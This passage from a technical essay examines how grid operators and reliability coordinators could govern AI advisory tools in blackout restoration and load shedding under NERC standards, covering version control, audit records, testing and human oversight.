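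A reliability coordinator (RC) could not practically approve every version of a model. If 20 transmission operators (TOPs) each retrained weekly, the RC would receive 1,040 submissions a year. If it took the full 30 days that NERC's *RM17-12 Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* allows, a TOP would have four newer versions by the time it got an answer. The RC can instead approve limits on a tool's output once and leave the TOP to show that each version stays within them.

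A TOP can still leave the tool out of its plan, and its operators may then use it, without the RC knowing, for any choice the plan leaves open. The RC can close this gap by asking about such tools when a plan arrives for approval. If the answer shows that the tool could lead the TOP to use a neighbour's lines, the RC has a good reason to find that the plan is not "coordinated and compatible" with the others under R5 of EOP-006-3.

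Under R3 of EOP-005-3, each TOP reviews its restoration plan annually and submits it to its RC on an agreed schedule. If the plan describes the tool, the reviewer can compare the description with the software now in use. But a TOP that replaced its model the day after a submission could use the new one for a year before the next submission, and for 13 months before the RC had to respond to it. R3 also does not require a list of software changes, so the RC should ask for one with each submission.

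### A cranking path that the plan does not list

Suppose a TOP's approved plan lists a main and a backup cranking path from a hydroelectric unit to a steam plant. After a blackout, a crew reports that a breaker on the main path has failed. The backup path takes 45 minutes to energize, and in 60 minutes the steam plant will be too cool to restart. An advisory tool recommends a path that is not in the plan and estimates that energizing it would take 25 minutes.

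The operator can use the backup path without asking anyone, because the RC has already approved it. The operator has a weaker basis for using the unlisted path. When NERC retired the old R7, it explained that a TOP may deviate from a plan it cannot carry out as expected, if its strategies allow for this. Here the plan still works, only more slowly. An instruction from the RC would give the operator a stronger basis.

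Before calling, the operator should check whether the hydro unit can hold the voltage. The tool's data list the path as 40 miles of overhead line at 230 kilovolts, which by PJM's figures produces about 12 megavars, and the unit can absorb 20. If two of those miles are actually underground cable, the total rises to between 21 and 41 megavars, and the line could trip or damage equipment. Software can help here if it shows how its advice depends on the data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes "counterfactual explanations", which show how a different input would change the output. In this case, one might be that the path is unusable if more than a mile and a half of it is cable.

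The call also takes time. If the operator waits more than 15 minutes for an answer, the backup path will be too slow as well, so it is best for crews to start preparing it during the call. If the RC agrees within five minutes, the unlisted path would deliver power half an hour after the recommendation.

The RC's operator has the TOP's approved plan in the control room, as R6 of EOP-006-3 requires, and can compare the proposed route with it. The operator mainly needs to check whether the route crosses another company's area and whether another island needs the same equipment. The TOP's operator should ask for an Operating Instruction that names the lines and repeat it back. A reply of "no objection" is not enough, because discussing options does not count as an instruction.

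A useful record would contain:

- the time, the version of the tool and its recommendation, with the alternatives it ranked lower;
- the breaker positions and line data it used, and how old they were;
- the operator's reason for accepting the advice;
- the RC's instruction, with a voice recording if there is one;
- what happened when the operator energized the path.

An auditor would start with the approved plan, which lists two cranking paths, and the breaker records, which show that the operator used a different one. With the recording, the auditor can see that the main path had failed and that the RC directed the change. Without it, the TOP appears to have failed to implement the cranking paths in its plan, which NERC could treat as a "Severe" violation, even if the operator made the same good decision.

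Records of the tool itself are the most likely to be missing. A TOP must keep every restoration plan in effect since its last audit, but EOP-005-3 does not require it to keep old models or the data they used. If three years pass between audits, a model retrained weekly will have had about 156 versions. Unless the company has kept the version in use at the time, nobody can check whether it would give the same advice again.

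### What the plan should state

A company that wants to use an advisory tool can settle most of these questions in the plan. The figures below are examples.

| Subject | What the plan might state |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The tool uses breaker positions that are less than two minutes old or that a crew has confirmed, and marks all others as unconfirmed |
| Outputs | It may recommend the next unit, a path from the plan's list, or a load block within the plan's limit |
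| Override | The System Operator on shift may reject any recommendation and log the reason later; the RC's instructions take priority over the tool |
| Time limit | A recommendation lapses after five minutes, or sooner if any breaker on the path changes position |
| Loss of data or software | Operators stop using the tool if it cannot confirm a set share of breaker positions, and continue from the printed plan |
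| Versions | Nobody updates the tool during an emergency; the log records its version; the company keeps old versions until after the next audit |
| Re-verification | Engineers run every new version on a fixed set of scenarios before it enters the control room |

Partial loss of data is more dangerous than a complete failure, because everyone knows to turn to the printed plan when the software stops. If a tenth of the breaker positions are wrong, the software still produces plausible advice, and an operator who has relied on it for hours may be slow to give it up. The plan therefore needs a threshold for switching the tool off.

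Companies will also have to collect their own records of such failures. Under the wording in NERC's 2017 petition, the event they must report is a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 continuous minutes. An advisory tool that fails while the ordinary displays still work would not qualify.

*AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, were not written for AI systems that learn by themselves or change frequently. It suggests that utilities ask who approves a model and how they track updates. According to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the US national laboratory NLR, CIP currently rules out cloud services for control-room models, so they have to run on the utility's own computers. This makes version control easier, because a vendor cannot replace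 a model without the utility's help.

Banning updates during an emergency would exclude controllers that adapt as conditions change, such as one version of HADREC. That is a loss, but nobody can properly test an adapted model during a blackout. A plan could let the software adapt its estimates of load or generator output while keeping its limits on voltage and block size fixed.

The five-year check under R6 is much too infrequent for re-verifying the tool. If a new version gives unsafe advice in 1 per cent of situations, a test on 100 scenarios has a 63 per cent chance of showing at least one failure, and a test on 300 has a 95 per cent chance. This holds only if the scenarios resemble real emergencies, so engineers should add every drill and every real event to the test set. They should also compare the new version's answers with the old one's. If the two differ in 12 of 300 scenarios, an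 engineer can examine all 12 in a day or two, and may find a problem that the automatic tests were not designed to catch.

### Approved options or free recommendations

A tool that can choose only from options in the approved plan is easier to defend. Engineers have studied each option, the reliability coordinator has seen it, and an auditor can check the choice against a list. The operator can also check the advice faster, since the remaining question is whether the equipment is intact.

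A tool that can choose only from a fixed list of restoration paths may not cope with damage the planners did not foresee. Suppose each of three listed paths has a 70 per cent chance of being usable after a blackout. If the chances are independent, at least one path will be usable 97 per cent of the time. But if all three start at the same substation, and that substation has a one in ten chance of being out, the figure falls to 88 per cent. Adding more paths from that substation cannot raise it above 90 per cent. A tool without a fixed list might suggest starting from a different blackstart unit. Ontario's operators made comparable changes without software in 2003.

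Recommendations from outside the approved list are useful mainly when no approved option works, so the plan can have the tool start by ranking the approved options that pass its checks. If none passes, the tool could propose something else, labelled as outside the plan, and the operator would call the RC before acting. The fallbacks in the TOP's strategies would have to state whether to proceed if the operator cannot reach the RC. There is much less reason to allow unlisted recommendations for load shedding, because a utility has hundreds of feeders to choose from, and software that ignored the list would also override earlier decisions about critical loads and fairness.

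Limiting the tool to approved options can slow restoration even when one of those options works. In the cranking-path example, the TOP would have lost 20 minutes by using the backup path. That delay matters little if the steam plant has hours of heat left, but it could determine whether the plant restarts that night if the backup path has its own fault. A plan could therefore also let the tool show an unlisted option when that option would save more than, say, 15 minutes and a unit is close to its deadline. The RC would still have to agree.

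### What regulators and control rooms have done

Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have issued a standard for algorithmic tools in emergency or restoration plans, although NERC's draft development plan lists AI tools as a subject for the next three years. Their most urgent work on AI concerns its demand for electricity. FERC's July order on large loads (FERC, 2026) describes NERC's plans to review its standards and registration rules for data centres and similar customers. They have given less attention to AI as a tool for operators. At a Senate hearing on 22 July, FERC commissioner David Rosner discussed predictive AI among several ways to improve reliability, according to ReliabilityFirst.

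The grid operators that have published their own assessments of AI are cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a symposium paper on PJM's experiments, concludes that AI has enormous potential which "will not be fully realized overnight". ERCOT's 2025 paper lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting batteries' state of charge and large flexible loads, and detecting unusual market prices. Neither involves recommending load cuts or restoration steps, and the paper describes real-time recommendations to operators as a possible benefit.

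The newest control-room tools mostly help operators make sense of alarms. EPRI (2026) offers a free test version of aLLarMa, which lets operators ask questions about alarms and network data in plain English. EPRI lists faster decisions among its benefits. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool, SEA-IT, which runs on the user's own computers and has Department of Energy funding. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, describes a 2026 conference panel where OATI, CAISO, PNNL and EPRI discussed what they have learned from deployments.

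Advisory tools could be valuable in a blackout, when alarms flood the control room, but no public trial appears to have measured how well operators shed load or restore a grid with and without one. A company could run such a trial in simulation with several shifts. Because shifts differ a lot in experience, each would work through two different restoration scenarios, one with the tool and one without it. Half the shifts would use the tool in each scenario, and the company could compare the time taken, the load restored and the number of unsafe steps.

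### Who has the final input

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC took the position that operators should have the final input on actions generated by AI. The white paper is not binding, but companies that operate grids support this position. ERCOT warns that language models are probabilistic and can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which limits their reliability in critical uses. It also says they lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. It sees them as supporting tools under expert oversight.

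The objection is that a person who has only seconds to approve an action adds little. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. She pointed to evidence that people are poor at watching for rare faults, and argued that when automation does the routine work, operators lose the skills they need to take over. Her evidence did not come from power grids, but grid operators who approve software's advice all day are in a similar position.

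The time available for a load cut supports her argument. In the earlier example, a BA had to be able to cut 700 MW within 15 minutes, which meant opening 140 feeders. If software proposed the feeders and the operator spent ten seconds checking each one, checking them all would take more than 23 minutes. In practice, the operator would approve the whole group with one command. The operator can judge the size and timing of the cut from frequency and reserves, but that approval would provide almost no check on the individual feeders, including any the software selected because an out-of-date register didn't show that they serve a gas compressor.

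NERC's position is therefore right for decisions that a person has the time and information to make. MISO's operators had 21 minutes before their first order near New Orleans, and the operator with the unlisted cranking path has time for a telephone call. For a large cut, the useful human check comes months earlier, when a planner compares the software's feeder groups with the register of critical loads. In a fast voltage collapse nobody has time to approve anything, so a learned controller would need a review beforehand at least as thorough as the one engineers give UVLS relay settings.
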